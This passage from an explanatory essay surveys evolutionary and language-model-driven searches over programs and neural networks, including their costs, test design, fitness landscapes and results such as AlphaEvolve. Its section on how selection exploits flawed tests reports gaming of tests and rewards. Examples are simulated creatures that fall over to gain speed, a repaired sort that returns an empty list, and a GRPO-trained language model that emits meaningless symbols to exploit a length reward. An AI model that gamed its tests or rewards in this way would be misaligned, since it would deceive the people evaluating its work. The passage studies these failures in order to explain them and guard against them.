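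Cheng and colleagues had language models search for better programs on eleven such problems. Each search took 70 to 400 iterations, ran for 40 minutes to 12 hours, and cost at most $20. One problem was to decide when a job with a deadline should run on cheap cloud computers, which the provider can take back at any moment, and when it should switch to full-price ones. The simulator came from the paper that had published the best known policy. On iteration 389 of 400, the search found a policy that increased the savings by 7% on average. Not every search succeeded. A program for sending data between clouds only matched the best existing one, and a method of compressing a model's parameters was less accurate than the existing method.

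Those times and costs exclude the researchers' own work of describing a problem and building the test, which typically took a few hours to a few days. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to build an inexpensive, accurate simulator of something like an operating system or a database. In the field they chose, other researchers had often already built the simulator.

The time needed to test a candidate varies widely between problems. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer needs about 0.7 milliseconds to check a method of multiplying matrices, one of the problems that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve worked on. Simulating five seconds of traffic on a network of 6,144 computers takes between 11 and 27 hours. Testing a fast-charging method on real battery cells takes about four days, some 500 million times as long as the matrix check. More computing power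 would speed up the network simulation but not the battery test, because it would not make the batteries age faster.

Programs that train AI models also take a long time to test because each test is a training run. *BRAPO* (2026) describes how a search over such programs can generate far more candidates than it can test, so candidates must be selected for testing before their scores are known.

### Cheaper tests and what they miss

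The developer can save a lot of computing by testing a small version of each candidate. Training a neural network takes computing roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a model with a hundredth of the parameters, trained on a hundredth of the data, needs about a ten-thousandth as much. But small trials can't reveal an advantage that appears only at full size, and they may favour designs that stop improving as they grow.

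Another way to save computing is to stop unpromising candidates early. Suppose the developer trains 1,000 candidates for 1% of a full run, continues the best 100 to 10%, and finishes only the best ten. The three stages use as much computing as 10, 9 and 9 full runs, or 28 in total instead of 1,000. But this favours candidates that do well early, which may not be the ones that would do best after a full run. A foal can walk within hours of birth, while a human baby takes about a year, so a search that scored animals on walking in their first week would discard humans. Strict time limits on a test similarly favour programs that run fast, even if slower ones would give better answers.

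A cascade gives each candidate a series of tests, each needing more compute than the last, and drops the candidate if it fails one. If one candidate in 1,000 is a real improvement, a search without a cascade needs about 1,000 full tests to find one. Suppose a quick first test passes 80% of the improvements and 5% of everything else. The search then needs only about 63 full tests, plus 1,250 quick ones, for each improvement it finds. It loses a fifth of the improvements, which might be acceptable if the losses were random. But a quick test usually relies on what worked before, so it is most likely to reject the most original designs.

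A model trained on past results can also predict a candidate's score without running the test. Its predictions are most reliable for candidates like those already tested, but a successful search soon produces different ones. The problem is worse when each test takes a lot of time or compute, because there are then few results to train on, and they come from candidates the search selected rather than from an even sample.

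Language models let a search run its own experiments between evaluations. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, built a search in which a language model can try out a program up to ten times before submitting it for an official score. They compared it with OpenEvolve, where the model writes each candidate in a single reply. The comparison used three language models on two design problems, packing items into bins as they arrive and deciding which job a machine in a workshop should do next. In five of the six comparisons, AgenticEvolve needed no more than 20 evaluations to match the final quality that OpenEvolve reached in runs of 180 iterations.

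In one run, the model began with a standard rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. It generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then wrote a rule that estimates how much space each placement will eventually waste, and adjusted it on the same 400 sequences. The standard rule used 6.6% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the new rule used 5.4% more on its first official evaluation.

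The savings in evaluations were even larger when the task was to find the equation behind a set of data. AgenticEvolve used 316 evaluations across twelve problems, compared with 3,988 for the same system without experiments and 12,000 for LLM-SR, an earlier method. It also predicted new data accurately on all twelve problems, while the version without experiments did so on eight and LLM-SR on three.

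These counts don't include the experiments, so they overstate how much testing the search avoided. On the equation problems, the model had the same training data as the official evaluator and could score its own candidates. Another system in the comparison, SR-Scientist, made only 83 official evaluations but used its data-analysis tool 5,421 times. The bin-packing result is stronger evidence that the search reduced testing, because Peng and colleagues kept the official test cases hidden. But the instructions stated the range of item sizes and how the sequences were drawn, so the model could generate realistic practice cases. Nobody can describe so precisely the situations that a generally intelligent machine would have to handle.

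Some tasks have no usable score. For these, *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the language model compare pairs of its own answers and uses its preferences to guide the search. Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring each one. If the model picks the better answer 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 comparisons will be right about 98% of the time. But if the model simply prefers longer answers, it will make the same mistake in most of the comparisons, and repeating them won't help.

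### How selection exploits a flawed test

A consistent error does more damage than luck because offspring can inherit whatever exploits it. Suppose the error in testing the 1,000 candidates once each comes from a flaw in the test that some designs exploit more than others. The winner again scores 10.2, of which 1.0 is ability and 9.2 comes from the flaw. Luck would disappear on a retest, but this 9.2 is part of the design, so the next generation starts with it and adds more. If the offspring always vary as much as the first generation did, after ten generations the score has risen by about 102 but ability by only 10. This assumes that exploiting the flaw doesn't harm ability. If it does enough harm, ability falls while the score keeps rising.

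Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who ran evolutionary searches. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that picked up speed by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement.

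In another case, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried to repair a faulty sorting program with GenProg, which evolves fixes to code. Their test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. Checking that the output contained all the original numbers would have ruled this out, but human programmers don't usually need such a check.

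A third example involves a test of learning, which any search for intelligence would need. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the poisonous objects in every generation so that the networks couldn't inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by doing the opposite of whatever had just been right. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

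Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often searches go wrong this way. They say, though, that a gap between the intended goal and the actual test is probably the most common source of surprises in the field. In all three examples, people discovered the gap by examining the winners. This is fairly easy with a falling tower or a short program, but much harder with a brain-sized network whose abilities nobody can read from its parameters.

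Liu and colleagues measured the effect directly, using existing data on the brightness of variants of a fluorescent protein. They trained a predictor on variants close to the natural protein, then used its predictions to guide a search. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted scores of the chosen variants rose to about 5.6, but their measured brightness fell to about 2.9. This is the worst case, because the predictor was trained once and never corrected.

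Their own system, Janus, keeps correcting its predictors. One language model writes both the candidates and the proxy tests, which are small programs that predict the candidates' scores. Janus adjusts the proxy tests to fit the real results so far, and favours those whose top choices include the candidates that actually did best. It also separately records how reliable each proxy test is for different kinds of candidate. The predictions only determine which candidates get a real test, and no candidate can become a parent until it has passed one. A wrong prediction therefore wastes an evaluation, but errors can't build up from parent to offspring.

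The language model's background knowledge helps when there are few real results. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave several predictors the results of 12 network simulations and had them estimate how many computers could send data at once before the network became congested. The language model's formula was off by an average of half a step on the scale they tested, and the best conventional predictor by about two steps. Across five design problems, Janus reached 99% of the improvement from a search without proxy tests, with 59.1% fewer real evaluations. This saves a lot of money when each test takes days, but it stretches the budget only about 2.4 times, a tiny part of the thirty orders of magnitude that Shulman and Bostrom thought might be needed.

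Hiding part of the test also helps. Cheng and colleagues used only 30% of their recorded workloads during the search for a cloud policy and judged the final program on the full set. Peng and colleagues checked the records of their bin-packing and workshop runs and found no sign that a model had accessed the hidden test cases. Hidden cases can expose a program that has memorised the visible examples, but not a flaw that both sets share. Holding back some of the food-and-poison trials, for example, would not have revealed the alternating pattern.

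Only a test of the real goal can expose such a flaw, and a developer can run few of these tests when each one takes a lifetime of learning. If the developer with 10²⁷ FLOP uses half for hour-long exams and half for lifetimes, that is enough for 140 million exams and 500 lifetimes, or one full test for every 280,000 exams. With generations of 1,000 candidates, selection could exploit a flaw in the exam for about 280 generations before the next full test could reveal it.

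## How large is the space of programs, and can selection find its way through it?

Even with a perfect, instant test, a search could not try every program. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so each extra bit doubles the number. In 2004 the computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had carried a different genome, that would have been enough to try every string of about 100 to 133 bits. Sixteen characters of ordinary text take up 128 bits. Baum concluded that evolution could not have found its designs by brute force. Shulman and Bostrom point out that he left out other planets, but even if the same search had run on 10²² planets, the limit would rise by only 73 bits.

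Counting strings overstates the difficulty of the search, because many programs do the same job. If one program in 2ᵏ works, blind guessing takes about 2ᵏ tries, however long the programs are. It would find a million-bit program in which only 50 bits matter after about 10¹⁵ tries. Nobody knows what fraction of programs would have general intelligence. Worden's estimate allows up to ten million bits for the design of an animal brain. If 99.99% of those bits could take any value, guessing the remaining 1,000 would still take about 10³⁰¹ tries.

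### How far apart the improvements are

Selection doesn't have to guess all the bits at once, because it keeps partial successes. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, gives a simple model of how much this helps. The best program has *C* bits, and from any other program the search can reach a better one by setting the next *R* bits correctly. It tries all 2ᴿ settings, keeps the best, and repeats this *C*/*R* times, so

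evaluations = 2ᴿ × *C*/*R*.

Raj assumes that a program able to learn what a person learns in 25 years would have 400 million bits. The number of evaluations then depends mostly on *R*:

| Bits that have to be right together | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 30 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 5 × 10³⁶ |

Doubling the program's length only doubles the number of evaluations, but adding ten bits to each gap can multiply it by nearly a thousand. Raj also assumes that each test takes longer as the program grows, up to 25 years for the finished one. With a billion candidates running at a time, the search would take about 170 million years if the gaps are 30 bits and 130 billion years if they are 40 bits.

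Raj offers this as a thesis, and he chose 30 bits only because 2³⁰ is about a billion, the size of his population. The model also makes the search easier by assuming that the positions of the next bits are always known. If an improvement required changing two particular bits that could be anywhere in the program, there would be 8 × 10¹⁶ pairs to consider. But a real program may have many possible improvements, and the search would need to find only one of them.

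### One space with three landscapes

A small example shows how the arrangement of scores changes the search. Take strings of 60 bits, divided into 20 blocks of three. A string's score is the sum of the scores of its blocks, and the best string is always the one with 60 ones. Three scoring rules produce three different landscapes:

| Ones in the block | Smooth | Flat | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
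| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The search starts from a random string, flips one random bit at a time, and keeps the flip unless the score falls. On the smooth landscape, every extra 1 raises the score, and the search finishes after about 240 evaluations.

On the flat landscape, the score rises only when a block is complete. All other flips in an unfinished block are *neutral*, meaning they leave the score unchanged. The search accepts these flips and wanders until each block happens to fill up, which takes about 580 evaluations. If it rejected neutral flips, it would never complete a block that started with fewer than two ones. Programs allow many neutral changes, for example in code that never runs, and a later edit may put that code to use.

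In the deceptive landscape, most blocks score higher when a one flips to a zero. A block of three zeros is a local optimum, because any single flip lowers its score from 2 to 1. Only a quarter of the blocks end up as three ones, so the chance that all 20 do is about one in a trillion.

A variation operator that flips three random bits at a time solves the problem. There are 34,220 ways to choose three bits out of 60, and for each stuck block exactly one of them turns its three zeros into ones. A search that switches to this operator once it is stuck finishes after about 110,000 more evaluations, in a space of 10¹⁸ strings. Whether a string is a local optimum therefore depends on which changes the search can make. But larger steps soon become impractical. With two deceptive blocks of 30 bits, the search would have to find the right set of 30 bits among about 10¹⁷ possible sets.

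### What theory can settle

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known *no-free-lunch theorems*. They showed that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible fitness function on a finite search space, so moving towards higher scores is no better on average than moving towards lower ones.

Pass-or-fail tests on strings of three bits show why. There are eight such strings, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible fitness functions. Suppose a search has tested seven strings and all of them passed. Only two of the 256 functions fit these results. The last string passes under one and fails under the other, so the seven results provide no information about whether it will pass.

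The theorems don't settle how well selection works on real problems, because nearly all the functions they average over are patternless lists of scores. Writing out a typical pass-or-fail function on 60-bit strings would take 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 140 petabytes. The fitness functions that people use fit into a few pages of code or depend on a physical world in which similar designs usually behave similarly. On problems with that much structure, some methods do far better than others. But the theorems undermine the idea that selection must beat guessing on any problem, given enough time. Selection needs a fitness landscape that suits its variation operator, and nobody has proved that the landscape for intelligence does.

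In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asks which kinds of structured problem selection can solve. He imagines an ideal rule that gives the best response to every situation. A candidate's performance is how often it agrees with the ideal rule, and selection can use only estimates of this overall figure. A class of rules is *evolvable* if some encoding and variation operator can reach nearly ideal performance with high probability from any starting point. The numbers of generations, candidates and test situations must grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

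Suppose the ideal rule is to eat a fruit exactly when it is red and soft, and that half of all fruit is red and half is soft, independently. An animal that eats everything is right 25% of the time. If it eats only red fruit, it is right 75% of the time, and if it eats only fruit that is both red and soft, it is right 100% of the time. Valiant proved that rules of this type, with any number of conditions, are evolvable when all combinations of features are equally common.

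Now suppose the ideal is to eat a fruit if it has an odd number of the features on a hidden list. Rules of this kind are called parity rules, and any two of them agree in exactly half of all situations. With 100 possible features, every wrong list scores 50%, even one that differs from the right list by a single feature. Parity rules are not evolvable, whatever the encoding or variation operator. But someone who sees individual fruits with the right answers can treat each fruit as an equation and work out the list from little more than 100 fruits. Vitaly Feldman later proved that selection in Valiant's sense can find exactly the classes of rules that a learner could find from approximate agreement scores alone.

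The limit applies to selection on fixed behaviour. A candidate that learns during its lifetime can see the individual fruits, so an outer loop of selection could solve parity by finding a program that solves equations. Valiant's theory doesn't establish whether selection can reach such a program through gradual improvements. No one has shown whether general intelligence is evolvable in his sense, and even if it is, evolving it might take far more generations than any computer could run.

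### A small genome for a large brain

Cotra uses figures of about 750 megabytes for the human genome and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses for the brain, which gives at least 130,000 synapses per byte. Listing which of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons each synapse leads to would take more than 400 terabytes, so the genome must contain rules for growing a brain and leave much of the detail to learning. Because the same rule applies in many places, one mutation can enlarge a whole region or alter every cell of one type. If each synapse had its own gene, the same change would need millions of mutations.

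Cotra based one of her lower estimates, the *genome anchor*, on this compactness. She supposed that a transformative model would need only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, while performing about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience. She also assumed that the model must acquire an ability that evolution selected for over whole lifetimes, such as learning quickly, so each training example lasts between one and 32 years of the model's time, with an average of about five. Training on one example per parameter would take about 10³³ FLOP, and her full calculation gives a median of 3 × 10³³, which is 30 million times less than the evolution anchor. An ordinary neural network that performs the same number of FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and her median for training it on similarly long examples is 10³⁸ FLOP.

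She doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact model. In an ordinary network, each parameter takes part in one to 100 operations each time the network runs, and the designers need to know little about how brains work. In a genome-like model, each parameter would have to control millions of operations. Designing one would be closer to programming by hand and would take much more specific knowledge. If it were easy, she argued, researchers would already have done it to save computation. A mouse's genome is about as long as a person's, so by the same reasoning a model that could quickly pick up new video games should have cost only about $2.25 million to train in 2020, yet nobody had managed to build one.

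Cotra's last reason was that even a good encoding might be hard to search. The path to a better model might be indirect, and gradient descent might not work at all. Selection doesn't need gradients, so it could still be tried, but an indirect path would slow it down too. An engineer who wanted to evolve compact descriptions of brains would also first need a decoder, a program that turns the descriptions into brains, just as a genome needs a cell to read it. Cotra found it more plausible to use the genome's size to limit how many of an ordinary network's training examples have to be long, though she was somewhat sceptical of that as well.

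### Selection on billions of parameters

Evolution strategies do without a compact encoding and change every parameter of a network separately. As the network grows, this makes the estimated direction of improvement noisier. In a space of *d* parameters, a random step is about √*d* units long, but only about one unit of it lies along the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Averaging *N* steps, weighted by their scores, keeps the useful part and shrinks the rest by a factor of √*N*. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore about

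√(*d*/*N*).

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, proved an exact formula for the error in a gradient estimated from random steps, for a score that changes linearly near the current model. With *d* parameters and *N* random steps, the average squared error is (*d* + 1)/*N* times the squared length of the gradient. A network with a million parameters therefore needs about a million random steps before the error is as small as the gradient itself.

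Salimans and colleagues gave an example in which extra parameters don't make the problem harder. If a model predicts one quantity from several inputs, copying every input doubles the number of parameters. Evolution strategies then behave exactly as before, as long as the noise and the learning rate are halved. The larger of two networks did slightly better on average on Atari games. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores and about 11 hours on a machine with 18. But these networks were tiny compared with language models.

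Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tested evolution strategies on seven language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using only 30 altered copies of the model for each update. The task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points. Two gradient-based methods, PPO and GRPO, gained about 18 and 21 points with the same number of evaluations of training questions. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither PPO nor GRPO got it above 0.5%. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used a single setting for evolution strategies, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the smaller gains from PPO and GRPO. The comparison is limited to one type of puzzle.

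In a second experiment they rewarded a model only for giving short answers. With GRPO, the model sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With evolution strategies, it didn't exploit the reward this way, even without the penalty.

Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a method that makes large populations practical. It builds the random change to each block of parameters by multiplying a random column of numbers by a random row, so the computer doesn't have to store a full-sized change for every copy of the model. This speeds up training more than a hundredfold for large models and populations. A model with 7 billion parameters did better with EGGROLL than with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model with 14 billion parameters improved from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition,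 but GRPO needed too much memory to compare the two methods at that size.

Kaya and Hashemi improved on this by changing how each copy is judged. EGGROLL tests every random change together with its mirror image, but their version tests each change once and compares it with the average of the other copies. This halves the squared error for the same number of evaluations. Across fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and equal running time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven and significantly worse in none.

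Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, used an even smaller population, of two, to improve models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, after switching off the usual rescaling of scores. With rescaling, the same models got worse or collapsed. This is probably because rescaling two unequal scores always gives +1 and −1, so one lucky answer moves the parameters as far as a large, real advantage does.

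These small populations are surprising because, with 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the noise is about 15,000 times as large as the signal. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain that language models tolerate huge random changes to their parameters. In their mathematical model, the harm done by the noise is proportional to the total curvature of the landscape divided by *N*. If the score hardly changes in most directions, adding more directions like these does little harm. Consistent with this, repeated experiments on a puzzle task found that the gain from an update grew with the population up to about 30 copies and then levelled off.

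Dailey and colleagues also found that for most of the training the parent kept improving even though all of its altered copies scored worse. The random steps that produce the copies are almost equally long, so curvature lowers all the copies' scores by similar amounts, and the remaining differences still show which directions are better. Smaller steps produced more copies that beat the parent, but they slowed training because random variation in the scores hid the real differences. As a control, they moved the parent a short way towards the best of the 30 copies each time, which worked less well than using the weighted average.

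A search that kept only copies better than their parent would have stopped early in these runs. Natural selection can't move a species towards an average of designs that all failed, because each new generation descends from organisms that survived. The results therefore show that scores alone can guide the training of very large networks, but they are weaker evidence about searches that keep the best candidates.

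### Why success may depend on pretraining

Nearly all the large models in these experiments had already been trained by gradient descent on huge amounts of text. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested how much this training had helped. They made random changes to the parameters of language models and measured the fraction that improved the score on a task. The fraction rose steadily as models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

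Helpful changes to a pretrained model can be common enough to find with a single round of random changes and selection. Gan and Isola tested up to 5,000 random changes to a model, kept the 50 best versions, and had them vote on each answer. With the same training compute, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It didn't improve a pretrained model with 0.1 billion parameters, and accuracy stayed near zero at every size for models that had not been pretrained.

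They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. When the network had been trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, random changes to it produced many different continuations, and some fitted a new straight line well. Without training, none came close to fitting the line. When the network had been trained on straight lines alone, it already fitted the line, so random changes did not improve the fit.

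In terms of the counting argument, pretraining raises the fraction of nearby candidates that work enough for blind guessing to find them. Some of the improvement is superficial. On GSM8K, one model gained 19.0 percentage points in accuracy from putting answers it already had into the required format, and 12.3 points from solving problems it had previously got wrong. The gains also levelled off with more guesses, and Gan and Isola suggest that further improvement might require searching outside the region where good solutions are common.

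Pretraining isn't strictly necessary. Dailey and colleagues trained a network of 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits from random starting values, using 16 copies for each update. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time, with populations of between two and 1,048,576. The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text per step, but used about 180 times as much processor time. A population of two did much worse. The gradient-trained model had a different design and used a basic form of gradient descent, so the lower error may not be entirely due to evolution strategies. Both networks were far smaller than the pretrained models in the other experiments.

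### When a language model writes the changes

Pretraining can also help a search over programs if a language model acts as the variation operator. Suppose an improvement requires one particular passage of 200 characters, and each character can be any of 100. Random generation would produce that passage once in 10⁴⁰⁰ attempts. A language model gives much higher probabilities to passages that resemble working code. If each character of the right passage carries only 0.1 bits of surprise for the model, the whole passage carries 20 bits. The model will then propose it about once in a million attempts, and a large search can make that many.

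A language model can also make several dependent changes in one step. If a program stores its data in a list and a table would be faster, a random edit to one line only breaks the program, but a language model can rewrite every line that uses the list. This is like flipping three bits at once on the deceptive landscape, except that the model uses its knowledge of programming to choose which bits to flip.

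The same knowledge makes some programs harder to reach. If the right passage is unusual and carries one bit of surprise per character, the model will propose it about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. That is far more often than random editing would produce it, but still too rarely for the search to find it. This group probably includes designs unlike anything people have written and designs that textbooks wrongly dismiss. A thousand requests may also produce many versions of a few familiar ideas, so the search tests fewer different candidates than it appears to. The fitness function can't correct this, because it scores only the programs that the model proposes.

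Adding some random mutations gives every program a chance of being found, but in practice they can find only short changes. AutoML-Zero, which built learning programs by random mutation, and AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write the changes, are at opposite ends of this trade-off. A designer can also ask several different models for proposals or keep unusual candidates that score slightly worse, but these measures widen the search only around what the models can already write. To reach a long and unfamiliar design, the search still needs a series of shorter changes that a model might plausibly propose, each scoring well enough to survive.

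## What have evolutionary searches over programs and models achieved?

Random mutation can sometimes find such a series of steps without a language model. The best-known demonstration used Avida, a simulated world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In 2003 Richard Lenski, who started the long-running *E. coli* experiment, and three colleagues reported 50 Avida runs. Each run began with a program that could copy itself but do nothing else, in a world with room for 3,600 programs.

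The experiment tested whether programs in Avida would evolve EQU, a function that compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they agree. Avida has only one logic instruction, and a program must use it at least five times to compute EQU. The shortest version anyone had written by hand took 19 instructions. Over about 16,000 generations, EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations.

Avida has 26 instructions, so a random sequence of 19 instructions has about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of matching a given program, and each run produced only about 60 million programs. Populations could evolve EQU because programs also received extra processing time for performing eight simpler logic functions, with more time for harder ones. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, so that programs received no extra time for partial progress, none of another 50 populations evolved it.

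In one run, it took 111 steps to get from the first program to the first that could compute EQU. Of these, 45 were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The last step before EQU appeared was one of the most harmful, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded the resulting program. Yet EQU depended on that step and stopped working when it was reversed.

### Evolving a program that learns

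In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published AutoML-Zero, a search for programs that can learn. Each candidate program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions, and one that adjusted the memory after receiving the right answer. All three parts began empty. Mutations added, removed or altered instructions. These came from a list of about 65 mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices, and none of the operations calculated a gradient.

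As the outer loop, the search rediscovered linear regression and then a two-layer neural network that learns by gradient descent, the method most developers now use as the inner loop. It then added several refinements that researchers already knew, such as averaging the parameters over time. The best program distinguished two kinds of small images with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by hand.

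This search tested on the order of 10¹² candidates. Google could test so many because one processor core got through up to 10,000 per second. If each test had taken an hour, the same search would have needed more than 100 million years on one core.

### Yampolskiy's challenge

Between these two experiments, Yampolskiy argued in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch and without human assistance. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" means that the search doesn't start from an existing version of the program, although it may use existing libraries. He explains "without human assistance" only for the human programmer in the comparison, who has to work alone, so it's unclear how much people may help the search.

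The examples Yampolskiy found fell far short. A system called AI Programmer needed 5,700 generations to write a program that printed "hi", and left random characters at the end. Printing "I love all humans" took more than six million generations. One review of the field reported that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops. John Koza, who established genetic programming in the 1990s, had obtained two patentable inventions from a 28.8-day run on a 1,000-node machine. Yampolskiy classed all such results as optimisation rather than programming. He thought that most of the field's progress came from using more hardware to search more of the space, much as random search would. He considered several explanations for the poor results and thought a lack of computing power was the most likely.

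AutoML-Zero meets the condition about starting from scratch and nearly meets the one about difficulty. A programmer who knows the method can write a two-layer network in less than an hour, though someone who had never heard of gradient descent would need far longer. The experiment also counts against likening selection to random search, because when good programs were rare, selection found them much more often than random search did in the same space.

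Even so, AutoML-Zero's programs were only a few dozen instructions long. Later searches evolved longer programs by having a language model write the changes. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human software, so such a search can start with an empty file and still get a great deal of human help, of a kind that Yampolskiy's conditions don't cover.

### Selection over trained models

Most evolutionary searches in machine learning leave the learning to gradient descent. Selection then makes the choices that gradients can't easily guide, such as how to connect the parts of a network. (Evolution strategies are the main exception.)

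In 2019 Real and other Google researchers published a search for designs of image-recognition networks. Each round took a random sample from the population, copied the best network in the sample with one change to its design, and discarded the population's oldest network. The search tested 20,000 designs in about a week on 450 graphics processors, or just under four processor-hours per design, using small networks and small pictures. The researchers then enlarged the best design, and it correctly classified 83.9% of the pictures in the standard ImageNet test, a record at the time. The search had a good starting point, because people had already decided that the network would consist of repeated small modules and had listed the operations each module could use.

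Google researchers later applied selection to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Their 2021 design, Primer, matched the quality of a standard design with about a quarter of the training computation, in a model with 500 million parameters. Most of the gain came from two small changes, one of which squared the output of a common function.

*Population-based training*, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, applies selection during training. A group of models trains in parallel with different settings, such as the size of each learning step. At intervals, the method copies the best models' parameters into the worst ones, changes the settings slightly and continues training. The self-driving car company Waymo used the method in 2019 for a network that detects pedestrians and cyclists. The network raised 24% fewer false alarms than a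 version with hand-tuned settings, and took half the training time and computing.

Selection can also combine trained models. In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI took a Japanese language model and two English models that specialised in mathematics, each with seven billion parameters. Their search adjusted how much each model contributed to each layer of a merged model. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the three original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%. The original models had already learned Japanese or mathematics through gradient descent, so the search only had to find a mixture that kept both skills.

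In 2025 another group at Sakana AI used merging to evolve a network from random parameters, without gradient descent. The network recognised handwritten digits, which networks trained in the ordinary way could do decades ago. Meanwhile, design searches began to rely on language models. In ASI-Arch, a Chinese system from the same year, language models proposed, wrote and tested new designs for one component of a language model. Its 1,773 experiments took 20,000 processor-hours, or about 11 each, and its creators counted 106 of the designs as improvements on the best earlier ones. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* now shows customers how to run similar searches, including an exercise that evolves the settings for adapting Google's Gemma model to a new task.

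### How a search with a language model works

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in 2023, showed that such a search could improve on the best known answer to a mathematical problem. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works in much the same way, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain:

1. **Archive.** The system keeps a database of programs and their scores. A person supplies the first program, which can consist of functions that do nothing but return a constant.
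2. **Choice of parent.** The system draws one program to improve and several others as inspiration.
3. **Edit.** It sends the language model these programs, their scores and a description of the problem. The model replies with passages of code to replace, and what to put in their place.
4. **Test.** The computer makes the replacements, runs the new program and scores it with a fitness function that a person wrote, which may be a cascade of tests.
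5. **Storage.** Promising programs go into the archive with their scores, and the loop starts again.

The archive keeps some low-scoring programs as well as the best ones because, as in Avida, a program with a poor score may be the parent of a good one. The archive may be divided into islands, populations that evolve separately for a while, so that one early success can't take over everywhere. AlphaEvolve combines islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes this as a balance between diversity and performance.

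FunSearch's best-known result is a short program that constructs a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. A cap set is a set of points, chosen from a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three in a line. The largest eight-dimensional cap set previously known had 496 points. Only four of 140 runs found the one with 512.

FunSearch could change a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and typically used millions of replies from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of replies, because it uses stronger models and gives them more information. With so few candidates to test, Novikov and colleagues could spend around 100 hours of computing on each one, whereas FunSearch's tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

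### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied to a large matrix by dividing it into blocks, so they don't help with large problems. AlphaEvolve also improved the known methods for 13 other matrix sizes.

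Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that uses gradient descent to search for matrix multiplication methods. AlphaEvolve improved the program through a series of 15 mutations, with changes that included adding noise and rewarding solutions made of integers and half-integers. Here too, selection improved the search program, while gradient descent found the methods.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the answers it matched are probably the best possible. Some improvements were tiny. In eleven dimensions, for instance, it fitted 593 spheres against a central one of the same size, where the previous record was 592.

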